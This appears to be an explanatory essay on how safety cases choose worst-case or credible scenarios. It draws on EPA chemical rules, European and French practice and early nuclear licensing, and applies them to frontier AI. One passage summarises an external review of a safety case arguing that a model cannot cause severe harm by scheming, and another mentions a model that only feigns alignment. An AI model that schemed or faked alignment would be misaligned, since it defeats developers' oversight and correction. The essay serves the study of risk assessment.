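# Choosing worst-case or credible-case scenarios for frontier AI deployment risk

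## What scenarios do in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear reactors and offshore oil platforms write them, as do some makers of aircraft and pacemakers, and a few developers of advanced AI models have begun to. Before writing a safety case, its author has to decide which scenarios it will cover. A scenario is a sequence of events leading from a source of danger to a defined harm. The author can cover the worst scenario that is physically possible, or only the severe ones that seem likely enough to matter, and the two choices can lead to opposite verdicts on the same plant or model.

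*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following specific rules of product design. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave companies little reason to assess the safety of their systems as a whole, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). The 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster in the North Sea led to a public inquiry under Lord Cullen. The UK's offshore regulations put the inquiry's main recommendations into effect, and operators in the countries around the North Sea now have to convince the authorities that an installation is safe (Pasman and Rogers, *Can we verify and intrinsically validate risk assessment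 results?*).

In a safety case, a system counts as unsafe until its operator argues convincingly that it is safe. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The scope sets out who can use the model and allows for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts around it. The developer has to write a new case for anything beyond that allowance. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

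A sound argument about pipe breaks proves nothing about floods. A finished safety case makes this easy to forget, because its author has looked for the smallest body of evidence that would credibly support the claim of safety. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that mapping every route to harm is a different job. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's worry that a persuasive case can hide failures that nobody examined. Leveson would rather have authors try to show that the system is unsafe.

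### Risk, worst cases and credible cases

The usual definition of risk comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. A risk analyst, on their account, answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

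A hazard is only the source of danger. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is large in a rowboat and small in an ocean liner.

Take an invented plant with two scenarios:

| Scenario | Frequency | Deaths | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage tank bursts | Once in 10 million years | 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| Transfer hose leaks | Once in 100 years | 2 | 0.02 |

The burst does 500 times as much harm as the leak, but the leak is so much more likely that it accounts for 200 times as many expected deaths. An owner who can afford only one repair would save more lives, on average, by replacing the hose.

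Kaplan and Garrick think it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because the product can be the same for a rare disaster and a frequent small accident. They propose a curve that shows the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. To draw it, the analyst ranks the scenarios by damage and adds up their probabilities, starting with the most harmful. For the invented plant, the chance per year is about one in 100 for two or more deaths and one in 10 million for 1,000 or more. A community might reasonably accept the first risk and still refuse the second.

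The ranking also depends on a frequency that nobody can check by counting. If the tank really bursts once in 50,000 years, the two lines rank equally. An error of that size is quite possible. Pasman and Rogers warn that analysts working independently can reach results that differ by orders of magnitude.

A worst-case scenario is the most harmful outcome that stated rules or physical limits allow, however unlikely. The author does not have to estimate how often it would happen, but someone still has to write the rules, such as whether one tank bursts or all of them do. A credible-case scenario is a severe scenario that the author judges likely enough, or well enough supported by evidence, that the safety case must cover it. The credibility limit is the frequency or standard of evidence below which the author leaves a scenario out. If the author sets the limit for the invented plant at once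 in a million years, the safety case leaves out the tank burst, and the worst remaining event kills two people.

Touzet and colleagues use a ranking of methods from the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, in which identifying the worst case is only one step above naming the hazard. The next steps up are plausible upper bounds, single best estimates, and a full risk curve. A credible case is closest to a plausible upper bound. The top step is a family of risk curves whose spread shows how much the experts or the data disagree.

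No list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who would have said there was no risk in reaching into his mailbox, because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, the American analysis of nuclear accidents published in 1975, distrusted it for this reason. They said that the possible accidents were infinite and that the study had missed some. Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and proposed adding a category called "other", whose probability they suggested estimating from the fact that no such accident had happened yet. This method works better for an industry with decades of operation than for an AI model on the day of its release.

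### Deterministic and probabilistic analysis

Engineers have two ways of working through a list of scenarios. In deterministic analysis, they pick a few severe events in advance, make pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and pass or fail the design by checking the result against a fixed limit. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a sudden breach in a reactor's cooling system. The analyst assumes that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same moment, and must show that the emergency cooling still prevents damage to the core.

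In probabilistic analysis, engineers try to include every accident sequence they can think of, sometimes thousands, and estimate a realistic likelihood and consequence for each. The result is a risk profile, such as the yearly chance of a core meltdown. The approach became more common after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where equipment failures and human errors compounded one another in ways that analysts who studied a fixed set of events had struggled to foresee.

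Touzet and colleagues surveyed five sectors and found both kinds of analysis in each.

| Sector | Fixed severe events | Analysis of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Major coolant pipe break under worst-case assumptions | Frequencies for thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | Engine failure at the most critical point of takeoff | Matrix of severity and probability |
| Cybersecurity | Severity scores for known flaws, largely ignoring the odds of an attack | Simulated yearly losses in money |
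| Finance | Stress tests against a deep recession or market fall | Loss that a portfolio should exceed on only 5% of days |
| US Navy submarines | Verified evidence that the hull stays watertight | Fire risk of new lithium-ion batteries |

These fields mix scenarios and probabilistic estimates less evenly than the table implies. The Navy's submarine safety program keeps probabilistic estimates out of certification because nobody can verify them, and engineers use them mainly for new technology with no track record. In cybersecurity, a severity score falls well short of demonstrating that a system withstands an attack. Nuclear power and aviation are the real precedents for combining scenarios with probabilistic estimates.

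Testing a system against a fixed list of events still requires a judgment about likelihood, because whoever draws up the list must decide which accidents are credible before the system can pass or fail. Touzet and colleagues want AI regulators to demand both deterministic and probabilistic analysis, but they concede that developers cannot yet supply strong deterministic guarantees, because they do not understand the inner workings of their models well enough to predict their behavior in every setting.

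### What the scenario is for

People use scenarios to decide where to build a plant, what its equipment must withstand, what the emergency services should prepare for, and whether the plant may run. A scenario that suits one of these decisions can be badly misleading for another.

Emergency planners have good reason to study a bursting tank, because they need to know how far a toxic cloud could travel once the safeguards have failed. The release that US regulators prescribe for chemical plants has a similar purpose. A regulator who used the same scenario to decide whether a plant may operate would learn almost nothing about how well it is run, because a careful owner and a careless one with identical tanks would get the same result.

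Planners can also err by relying on scenarios that are too mild. Reactor designers size pumps and cooling systems using design basis accidents, the fixed events that a plant must withstand. If the design passes, the safety systems work in every one of these accidents, so an emergency planner who considered only them would prepare for very little. A land-use planner who considered only the leaking hose might allow houses next to the tank.

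AI developers face most of these questions too. Deciding to release a model resembles granting permission to operate, safeguards correspond to design, and incident response corresponds to emergency planning. Siting has no close equivalent, although choosing who gets access to a model serves some of the same purposes.

### Frontier AI and the safety engineers' objection

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones in existence. Deploying a model means releasing it to certain users or using it for real tasks, including inside the developer's own company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Developers tie many of their decisions to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they commit to strengthening safeguards or holding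 a model back. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before it deploys a model that reaches the "High" threshold, and at "Critical" it requires safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity for the first time. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

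A threshold specifies a level of ability, and developers need a scenario to connect that ability to harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore hold that a developer must justify the threshold itself in the safety case by explaining why a model below it is safe enough to deploy.

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI developers and researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case and left out much of the method. Safety engineers start by describing the system and its surroundings and identifying the hazards. They then reduce the risks throughout the system's life, from early design to retirement, and the safety case records that work. Much of the AI literature starts near the end, with tests on a finished model. Aircraft engines, the critics note, are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, and a test flight without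 a crash is only part of the evidence. Their sharpest point concerns justification. AI authors defend safety cases by citing their record in other industries, and if the methods behind that record do not carry over, the defense fails. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments* makes a similar complaint

. AI researchers, according to that 2026 paper, have done little to adapt the general techniques of system safety and software safety.

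One published case gives the objection some support. Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. A six-person outside team led by Stephen Barrett reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish the tests. But they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, and they found no definition of "severe harm" and no published hazard analysis. DeepMind may have done such an analysis privately, since the reviewers had little contact with the company. To proceed, the reviewers defined severe harm themselves as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands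 of casualties.

DeepMind's argument assumed that a misaligned model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans. The reviewers looked for counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' own threshold. The CrowdStrike case is a stronger counterexample, because a model might need no more stealth to make such a change deliberately than the people who made it by accident.

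People who write AI safety cases have answers to some of these criticisms. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that the methods were at an early stage, and their sketch does list a report on risk identification among the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers the technical defense that traditional safety cases depend on well-understood components that give the same output for the same input, and that frontier models break nearly all such assumptions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new complexity at each level of capability makes the rigor of aviation or nuclear power hard to match. The company also wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would make the safety argument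 part of development, as the York critics ask.

Unpredictable behavior is a good reason to distrust component failure rates, but developers still need to define the harm and publish the scenarios. An unpredictable system probably also needs a more careful search for hazards than a pump does. Feakins and colleagues have not solved the problem of finding those hazards either. For their worked example, they took two hazardous events from earlier AI sketches: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only appears to share its developers' aims. They ask who should decide which hazards belong in a safety case, but do not answer.

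## Deciding whether to prescribe a worst case: chemical plants

Chemical regulators use two approaches to decide which accidents a plant's operator must analyze. The US government prescribes a worst-case accident and requires every operator to calculate its effects by the same rules. In Europe, operators choose which accidents to analyze and defend their choice to the authorities.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote the American rule to carry out a 1990 instruction from Congress. The rule applies to sites that hold more than a set quantity of a listed toxic or flammable chemical, including refineries, paper mills, refrigerated warehouses and waterworks. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1996) gives the original rule and the reasons for it. The text in force in June 2026 is *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions* (1994) in the eCFR, the government's online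 edition of federal regulations.

### The prescribed release

The rule defines a worst-case release as the escape of the largest quantity of a listed chemical from a failed vessel or pipe that causes harm at the greatest distance. The owner reports the distance to an "endpoint". EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) describes this as roughly the point where a toxic cloud, a fire or a blast stops causing serious injuries. For an explosion, the endpoint is a pressure of 1 pound per square inch (psi) above normal, which can shatter windows and partly demolish houses.

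The worst-case quantity is the most that any one vessel or pipe holds. EPA considered adding liquid that might drain from connected equipment, but decided that it would mostly prolong the release rather than speed it up. An owner whose written limits forbid filling a tank past halfway may analyze a release of half a tank, but overfilling it then breaks EPA's rule. According to EPA's *Worst-case release from smaller process with larger distance to endpoint*, a smaller quantity becomes the worst case if higher temperature, higher pressure or a position near the fence lets the harm reach farther off site.

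In the prescribed worst case, a toxic gas escapes over ten minutes, even if it is stored as a liquid under pressure. The owner of a tank with 10,000 pounds of ethylene oxide therefore assumes a leak of 1,000 pounds a minute. A toxic liquid spills all at once and spreads until the pool is one centimeter deep or reaches a wall. The release rate is then the rate at which the pool evaporates.

The worst case assumes a wind of 1.5 meters per second, about walking pace, and very stable air, so the gas drifts away with little mixing. An owner may assume less hazardous weather only if local records show that conditions were never this bad in the previous three years. The worst case also assumes that toxic gas escapes at ground level, and that toxic liquids are at the highest daily temperature of those three years or the process temperature, whichever is higher.

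Owners may count passive safeguards, which work without power, moving parts or people. Dikes, containment walls and buildings qualify if they would survive whatever caused the release. If a building stays standing, gas reaches the open air at 55% of the rate at which it is released indoors. Owners may not count active safeguards, such as automatic shut-off valves and water sprays. Some companies asked EPA to make an exception for systems that had backups and were unlikely to fail. EPA refused because explosions had destroyed water pipes for firefighting.

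EPA's *Must I anticipate a specific cause for the worst-case scenario* says that the owner does not have to name a cause for the tank's failure or consider its probability. This prevents the owner from shortening the distance by arguing that the steel is too thick to corrode and that no truck can get near the tank.

EPA concedes that very high process temperatures or pressures, or unusual weather, could cause a more severe release than the prescribed worst case.

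### The alternative release

Most owners must also analyze at least one "alternative" release. It must be more likely than the worst case and reach an endpoint beyond the fence, unless no such accident exists. The rule suggests split transfer hoses, leaking flanges and overfilled tanks. EPA's *Criteria for selecting alternative release scenarios* tells owners to consider their own accidents from the past five years and the failures identified in their hazard reviews.

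| | Worst case | Alternative release |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Largest amount in one vessel or pipe | Whatever the chosen accident lets out |
| Release time | Ten minutes for toxic gases; liquids spill at once | Depends on the accident |
| Weather | Wind of 1.5 m/s, very stable air | Typical for the site; EPA's tables use 3 m/s and neutral air |
| Safeguards credited | Passive only | Passive and active, if they would survive |
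| Cause | Not needed | Optional |
| Minimum number | One for all toxics, one for all flammables | One for each toxic, one for all flammables |

EPA originally planned to call these releases "more likely" scenarios. It changed the name because catastrophic releases are rare and the phrase seemed to imply that one would happen.

The worst case helps determine how much of the prevention program a site's owner must carry out. The owner can skip most of it if nobody lives, works or gathers within the worst case's reach, the site has had no accident that did harm beyond the fence in five years, and the owner has coordinated with the local emergency services. A town can also use the worst case to compare its plants, since every owner uses the same assumptions.

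EPA "strongly urges" emergency planners not to rely on the worst-case distances, and recommends the alternative releases as a more reasonable basis for planning. The weather prescribed for the worst case is rare and seldom lasts long. The calculated distances can reach 25 miles, but few measurements exist from that far away. A planner who relied on such a distance might try to evacuate a whole county and neglect the streets next to the plant.

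Alternative releases also bring prevention back into the analysis. In *The development of alternative case scenarios for hazard analyses under section 112(r)(7)* (1997), Woodward-Clyde Consultants expected most people to recognize the worst cases as exaggerated. They believed that working out a likelier accident would make owners think harder about precautions.

### A tank of propane

The worst case for a flammable gas is simple enough to work out by hand. The owner assumes that everything in the tank forms a cloud and explodes. In an appendix to the guidance, EPA (1999) gives the distance at which the blast falls to 1 psi:

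D = 17 × (0.1 × W × H_f / H_TNT)^(1/3)

D is the distance in meters and W is the weight of fuel in kilograms. H_f is the energy released by burning a kilogram of the fuel, and H_TNT is the energy of a kilogram of TNT, which EPA puts at 4,680 kilojoules. The ratio H_f/H_TNT converts the weight of fuel into an equivalent weight of TNT. EPA assumes that only a tenth of the fuel's energy goes into the blast, hence the factor 0.1. The factor 17 makes D the distance at which the blast pressure is 1 psi.

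A kilogram of propane gives off 46,333 kilojoules, or 9.9 times as much as TNT. For a tank of 10,000 kilograms:

D = 17 × (0.1 × 10,000 × 9.9)^(1/3) = 17 × 21.5 ≈ 365 meters

A tank of 100,000 kilograms gives a distance of about 786 meters. Ten times the propane only slightly more than doubles the distance, because distance grows with the cube root of the mass. The area inside the circle, and so perhaps the number of people in it, increases more than fourfold.

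Because the rule counts one vessel at a time, an owner who replaces the large tank with ten small ones can report 365 meters instead of 786. The site is safer if the small tanks are far apart, but if they are close together, the first explosion may set off the others. This happened in 1984 at San Juan Ixhuatepec, near Mexico City, where a fire at a liquefied petroleum gas depot burst one tank after another and killed about 500 people.

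### How the worst case became milder

EPA's first draft, in 1993, was much stricter. It would have required owners to assume that every safeguard failed and that the entire contents of a process's connected vessels escaped instantly. The agency received about 770 written comments. In hundreds of them, commenters said that the scenario was technically impossible for a complex plant, and that neither the public nor the company would learn anything from such a non-credible event.

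EPA (1995) reopened the question for comment, and the final rule relaxed the worst case. The scenario became a release from a single vessel or pipe rather than the whole process, with toxic gases escaping over ten minutes rather than instantly. Owners could also take credit for passive safeguards and written limits on quantity. Some commenters opposed these credits because dikes and procedures can fail. EPA replied that it was unrealistic to assume the failure of a barrier built for that very event, and that written limits had a good record at many sites. In allowing the credits, EPA made a single judgment about likelihood for every plant in the country.

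Some engineers thought the revised rule still got the physics wrong. *Defining Worst Case Releases for the EPA Risk Management Program* (Marx and Cornwell, 1996) compares three ammonia tanks of different sizes, each with a three-inch outlet. If the outlet pipe breaks, ammonia escapes from all three at 93 kilograms per second, because the size of the hole sets the rate. The ten-minute rule gave the same figure for the middle tank, whose size Marx and Cornwell had chosen to produce that match. The small tank held half as much, so the rule halved the rate and understated the danger. For the large tank, the rule doubled the rate to a level they considered impossible.

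The small tank is the more serious problem, because a worst case should not be milder than an ordinary broken pipe. The large tank is a weaker example because Marx and Cornwell assumed that the largest pipe connection breaks, whereas EPA wanted to cover the failure of the tank itself, which can empty it faster than any outlet. They also used a proprietary model of the kind that consultants sell, and recommended more sophisticated modeling. Their calculation still shows that a fixed rule can err in either direction, and that finding out which requires the detailed analysis the rule was meant to avoid.

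EPA changed the flammables rule in 1999, after the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, sued over the assumption that all the liquid in a tank turns to vapor and explodes. EPA had thought that companies seldom put containment walls around flammable liquids, for fear of fire. The institute answered that many do, in a way that keeps a burning pool away from the tanks. EPA accepted the argument as part of a settlement, and under its *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (1999), owners now count only the vapor that rises from the pool in the first ten minutes. The change took effect on June 21, 1999, the day the first plans were due.

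It made the treatment of flammable liquids consistent with that of toxic ones, and it is probably more physically accurate for a gentle spill into a walled basin. But it also bases the worst case on only one kind of spill. Fuel that pours over the side of a tank breaks into droplets and can form a far larger cloud than a still pool, as it did at the Buncefield depot in England in 2005.

### Who may see the results

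In 1996 EPA expected to put the plans online so that residents could compare their local plant with others in its industry and press the owner to reduce the danger. Security agencies and chemical companies objected that a searchable list of worst cases would show terrorists which tanks to attack. Congress sided with them in August 1999 and restricted access to the worst-case and alternative results. People can now read the results in federal reading rooms, for up to ten sites a month plus those near their home or work, and may take notes but not copies. The same law exempted flammable fuels that a site burns itself or sells at retail. EPA had refused that exemption because it lacked evidence that propane is less dangerous as a fuel.

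The restriction weakened one of the main arguments for a prescribed worst case, because comparable figures put less pressure on an owner when neighbors have to make an appointment to see them. In 2024, EPA added duties to inform the public, and owners have until May 2027 to comply.

### Europe: operators choose a set

The European law takes its name from Seveso, the Italian town where a chemical reactor released a cloud of dioxin in 1976. The Seveso directives require operators to prevent major accidents and governments to keep homes at a distance from dangerous plants. Each country chooses its own method, so many operators start with a long list of possible accidents and have to cut it to the few that will determine how close people may live to the plant.

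An EU research project called ARAMIS, in the early 2000s, tried to make this selection systematic. It had two stages. In the first, the analyst identifies every major accident that the plant could suffer if its safeguards did nothing. Tugnoli, Gyenes and colleagues (2013), in *Reference criteria for the identification of accident scenarios*, set out the steps:

1. The analyst lists the dangerous substances and sorts the equipment into 16 classes, such as pressurized storage, pipe networks and reactors.
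2. Equipment that holds less than a threshold quantity drops out.
3. Each remaining item gets its possible "critical events" from a list of 12. They include a leaking pipe, a collapsing roof and a catastrophic rupture.
4. For each critical event, the analyst draws a tree of causes on the left and a tree of consequences on the right. The two trees meet at the critical event and form a diagram shaped like a bow tie.

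For a gasoline tank, the left side might run from a stuck level gauge to overfilling. The right side runs from the spill to a pool of gasoline, which becomes a pool fire if it ignites at once. If vapor spreads before igniting, the result is a flash fire or an explosion.

In the second stage, the analyst estimates how often each cause occurs and accounts for the barriers on the branches of the bow tie. ARAMIS grades a barrier by its level of confidence, and each level makes the accident ten times rarer. Suppose staff would overfill the tank once in ten years. An alarm that fails one time in ten and an automatic valve that fails one time in 100 would reduce spills to once in 10,000 years, as long as the two fail independently. Barriers on the right side, such as a dike, can also make the outcome less severe. The analyst then assigns each outcome to one of four consequence classes and plots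 its class against its frequency. The outcomes above a limit on this chart become the reference accident scenarios. The limit is stricter for worse consequences, so an accident that could kill people outside the fence must be rarer than a minor one for the operator to leave it out.

Tugnoli and colleagues kept the bow ties but proposed their own selection rules for land-use planning:

| Test | Include | Depends on national policy | Can leave out |
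|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At least once in a million years | Rarer than that | – |
| Type of harm | Fireball, flash fire, vapor explosion, toxic cloud | Pool fire, jet fire, confined explosion | – |
| Time to react | Too little to protect anyone | Some action may work | Shutting down may stop it |
| Barriers | None, or only active devices and procedures | Passive | Inherent in the design |

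The strictest result of the first three tests decides the category, which the analyst then revises to account for barriers. A scenario can also qualify on its history if the same kind of release occurred in at least two past accidents and in at least 2% of those on record. Tugnoli and colleagues acknowledge that this cut-off is arbitrary. They set the frequency limit by analogy with the levels of individual risk that regulators tolerate. Analysts in some countries, including Italy, neglect scenarios below a limit that varies from once in a million years to once in 100 million years, so the same rupture can be included in one place and neglected in another.

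ARAMIS and Tugnoli and colleagues treat the alarm and the valve differently. On the ARAMIS chart, the two devices make a spill 1,000 times rarer, which may be enough to remove it from the list. Tugnoli and colleagues refuse to drop a scenario because of active devices or procedures, since these make the accident rarer but still possible. They give full credit only for inherent safety, such as a tank built so that a vacuum cannot collapse it. Their rule is harder to abuse, but it gives the operator less reason to install a better valve. When they tried it on a standard tank of flammable liquid, every critical event on the list still led to at least one outcome that planners had to consider, and none could be removed without details of a real site.

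In 2001, the engineer Faisal Khan approached the same problem with "maximum credible accident scenarios". Khan thought worst cases were too improbable to guide decisions about safety spending. In his method, the analyst works out how much damage each accident could do to nearby people, property and the environment, considers the damage alongside the accident's probability, and keeps the most damaging accidents that are still realistic. Like the ARAMIS chart, the method requires a frequency for every candidate accident, however rare.

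### France before and after Toulouse

French regulators used to take much the same approach as EPA. They had operators calculate severe accidents and ignore probability, on the theory that measures adequate for the worst accident would also protect people from lesser ones. On September 21, 2001, a store of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertilizer plant in Toulouse, killing about 30 people and injuring thousands. The deterministic method had missed this scenario, and the zones around the plant were based on other severe accidents, mainly toxic releases.

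INERIS, the French institute for industrial risk, was already drafting a more graduated method, which Descourriere, Bernuchon and colleagues (2002) described in *Improvement of the hazard identification and assessment*. It has three levels, none of which uses probabilities. The maximum physically possible scenario assumes that every safeguard is out of action. The reference scenario includes the effects of inherent and passive barriers, and of a few active ones that meet a quality standard. The residual scenario adds the effects of the operator's automatic systems and emergency procedures.

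In their example, the reference scenario for a pressurized chlorine tank outdoors is the rupture of the whole tank. That scenario is excluded if the tank stands in a containment room, is shielded from heat and impact, meets the pressure codes and has automatic protection against overfilling and overpressure. Even then, a broken pipe remains a scenario. The assumed duration of the leak depends on how quickly somebody would stop it. It is almost 30 minutes for an unprotected pipe outdoors, about ten in a ventilated containment room, and about two during loading, when staff are standing by an emergency stop. At the same flow rate, the outdoor pipe would release about 15 times as much chlorine as the loading pipe.

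Descourriere and colleagues suggest a different user for each level: the physical maximum for the emergency services, the reference scenario for land-use planning, and the residual scenario for an operator who wants to demonstrate good management. EPA gives emergency planners the opposite advice. Both positions are defensible, since the fire brigade should know the worst it might face but should probably not base its routine plans on it. Descourriere and colleagues call the choices behind the reference scenarios "arbitrary" and conclude that everyone concerned has to agree on them. Earlier comparisons had found that expert teams differed, particularly in how they defined the scenarios.

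France went further than the draft by bringing in probability. A law of July 2003 required hazard studies to consider how likely accidents are, how fast they develop and how severe they are, and created new plans to control building around dangerous sites. An order of 2005 set five classes of probability, from more than once in 100 years down to less than once in 100,000 years. An accident in the rarest class can be left out of the building plan only if every route to it has a passive barrier, or if every route has at least two technical barriers and the accident would stay in the rarest class even if one of them failed.

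This last condition is the best idea in the French system because it lets planners use probabilities without making the whole argument depend on one optimistic figure. It might not have protected Toulouse, though, because planners can only assign a probability to an accident that someone has listed.

### Estimating total risk from the worst event

Around 2000, Hirst and Carter of the Health and Safety Executive, the UK's safety regulator, proposed another use for the worst case, as a quick way to estimate the risk from a whole site without analyzing every accident. The assessor needs only the number of deaths in the worst event and that event's frequency. The method assumes a standard relation between size and frequency, in which accidents that kill ten times as many people are ten times rarer.

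Suppose that the worst event at a plant would kill 100 people and happens once in a million years. On this assumption, accidents that kill at least ten people happen once in 100,000 years, and fatal accidents of any size once in 10,000 years. Together, these accidents cause about 0.0005 expected deaths a year. The worst event contributes 0.0001, so smaller accidents contribute about four-fifths of the total. Hirst and Carter also gave extra weight to accidents with many deaths, because society minds one disaster with 100 victims more than 100 separate deaths.

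The result is rough, and they offered it only as a screen for deciding how much further analysis a site needs. Any error in the estimated frequency of the worst event changes the total by the same factor, so if the true figure is once in 100,000 years, the total is ten times too low. The assumed relation between the size and frequency of accidents may also not fit the site. A site with one huge tank and little else has fewer small accidents than the method predicts, and one with hundreds of leaky valves has more. The method can't yet be used for AI, because nobody has the accident record needed to show how the frequency of AI disasters falls as they get larger.

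### What each approach buys, and how people game it

A prescribed worst case makes sites comparable and is easy to check. An official can verify the propane calculation in a minute. It also leaves less room for wishful thinking, because the owner's confidence in the plant does not affect the result. But an owner can still shorten the reported distance by changing the inputs. Splitting one tank into several does this whether or not the new tanks are far enough apart. Declaring that the 100,000-kilogram propane tank is kept half full cuts the distance from 786 meters to 624. Smaller stocks can also mean more deliveries, and each delivery adds a risk of a split transfer hose, which the worst case ignores.

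Owners may also choose their own dispersion model, provided that it uses the required conditions and meets industry standards. In EPA's example of the ethylene oxide tank, the guidance gives a distance of 3.6 miles, while two other models give 2.2 and 2.7. For a spill of acrylonitrile, a toxic liquid, the distances range from 1.0 to 2.9 miles. An owner with a school two miles away therefore has a reason to choose a model that puts the school outside the affected area. A regulator who wants fully comparable figures has to prescribe the model as well as the accident.

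A rule of this kind depends on a measurable limit to the harm. The contents of a tank limit the accident, and an inspector can read the tank's capacity off a drawing. No such figure limits the harm that someone could do with an AI model, so an AI regulator would have to prescribe assumptions about the user instead. EPA's treatment of safeguards is easier to apply to AI. Content filters, monitoring and account bans are active safeguards in EPA's terms because they depend on running software or on staff who respond. A worst case defined as in the American rule would give a developer no credit for them. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data is more like storing less chlorine, and the developer would get credit for it if it worked.

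Letting operators choose their scenarios is more realistic and rewards prevention. The owner of the chlorine tank benefits from building a containment room, and the analysis focuses on the hoses and valves that cause most accidents. But the regulator has to check hundreds of judgments. America's alternative releases have the same weakness, since an owner can pick the mildest leak that crosses the fence.

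A frequency limit encourages people to split one accident into several rarer ones. If a tank ruptures three times in a million years, from five equally likely causes, each cause on its own falls below a limit of once in a million years. A bow tie partly prevents this, because all the causes lead to the same rupture and the analyst has to add them up. Credit for barriers is harder to check. The alarm and the valve on the gasoline tank cut spills from once in ten years to once in 10,000 only if they fail independently. If both rely on one sensor that fails one time in ten, a spill happens about once in 100 years. An operator can also shorten the list of accidents without any arithmetic by declaring an event "not credible", as some British safety reports did.

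## Deciding what counts as credible: nuclear reactors

EPA limits its worst case for a chemical plant to the contents of a single tank. Nuclear regulators could not easily have used a similar approach. A reactor that lost most of its radioactive contents near a city could kill thousands of people, so a regulator who insisted on that scenario would probably have had to reject most sites. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) instead asked whether the neighbors would be safe in the worst accident that experts considered credible. Officials, engineers and critics then argued for two decades about how to decide which accidents qualified.

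### The maximum credible accident

The Atomic Energy Commission took charge of American nuclear technology in 1947. From 1954 the law required it both to promote and to regulate nuclear power (Walker, 1992, *Containing the Atom*). It therefore had an interest in its own decisions about which accidents were too unlikely to consider.

In the 1950s, a company that wanted to build a reactor had to send the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) a hazards report estimating how much radiation the neighbors would receive in the "maximum credible accident". *Calculation of Distance Factors for Power and Test Reactor Sites* (DiNunno, Anderson et al., 1962) defines this as an accident whose potential hazard is at least as great as that of any other credible accident during the plant's lifetime. For a water-cooled reactor, engineers usually chose the complete rupture of a major pipe. In this accident, the cooling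 water flashes to steam, the fuel melts, and some radioactive material reaches the air inside the containment building, the sealed shell around the reactor.

Nobody had attached a number to "credible", though some experts wanted one. In 1950 the AEC's safety advisers were worried about an explosion at the Hanford reactors in Washington State. They would have accepted proof that the chance of a disaster was one in a million (Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*). General Electric, which ran the reactors, had too little operating experience and computing power to prove this.

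In 1957 Congress was preparing a law on compensation for nuclear accidents and asked how bad an accident could be. Brookhaven National Laboratory's report, WASH-740, estimated that if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed, the accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, some of whom refused to give a number, and put the chance at around one in a million per reactor per year. It admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure.

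The AEC's licensing accident and the one in WASH-740 both begin with lost coolant and melted fuel. The main difference is that the containment building holds in the licensing accident but fails in WASH-740.

### Writing the accident into law

Companies' hazard reports varied widely. *Petition for Rule Making Accident Dose Criteria* (Parillo, 2019) reports that in 1959 the AEC's licensing director blamed this partly on differences between reactors, but more on differences in engineers' judgment. Applicants wanted to know in advance what would pass. The AEC invited comments on general criteria in 1959, proposed numerical ones in February 1961, and adopted them in April 1962 as Part 100 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 100).

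The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the AEC's own panel of safety experts, had advised against numbers. Its *Reactor Site Criteria* (1960), a letter to the AEC's chairman, warned that nobody could prove the figures correct, that they would give a false sense of certainty, and that an applicant who met them might stop looking for problems with the site. The committee did use a standard accident of its own to check applicants' calculations, but it called this accident an "arbitrary artifact" useful only as an aid to judgment.

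The AEC adopted nearly the same accident. DiNunno and colleagues set out the calculation in a technical document, TID-14844, that accompanied the rule:

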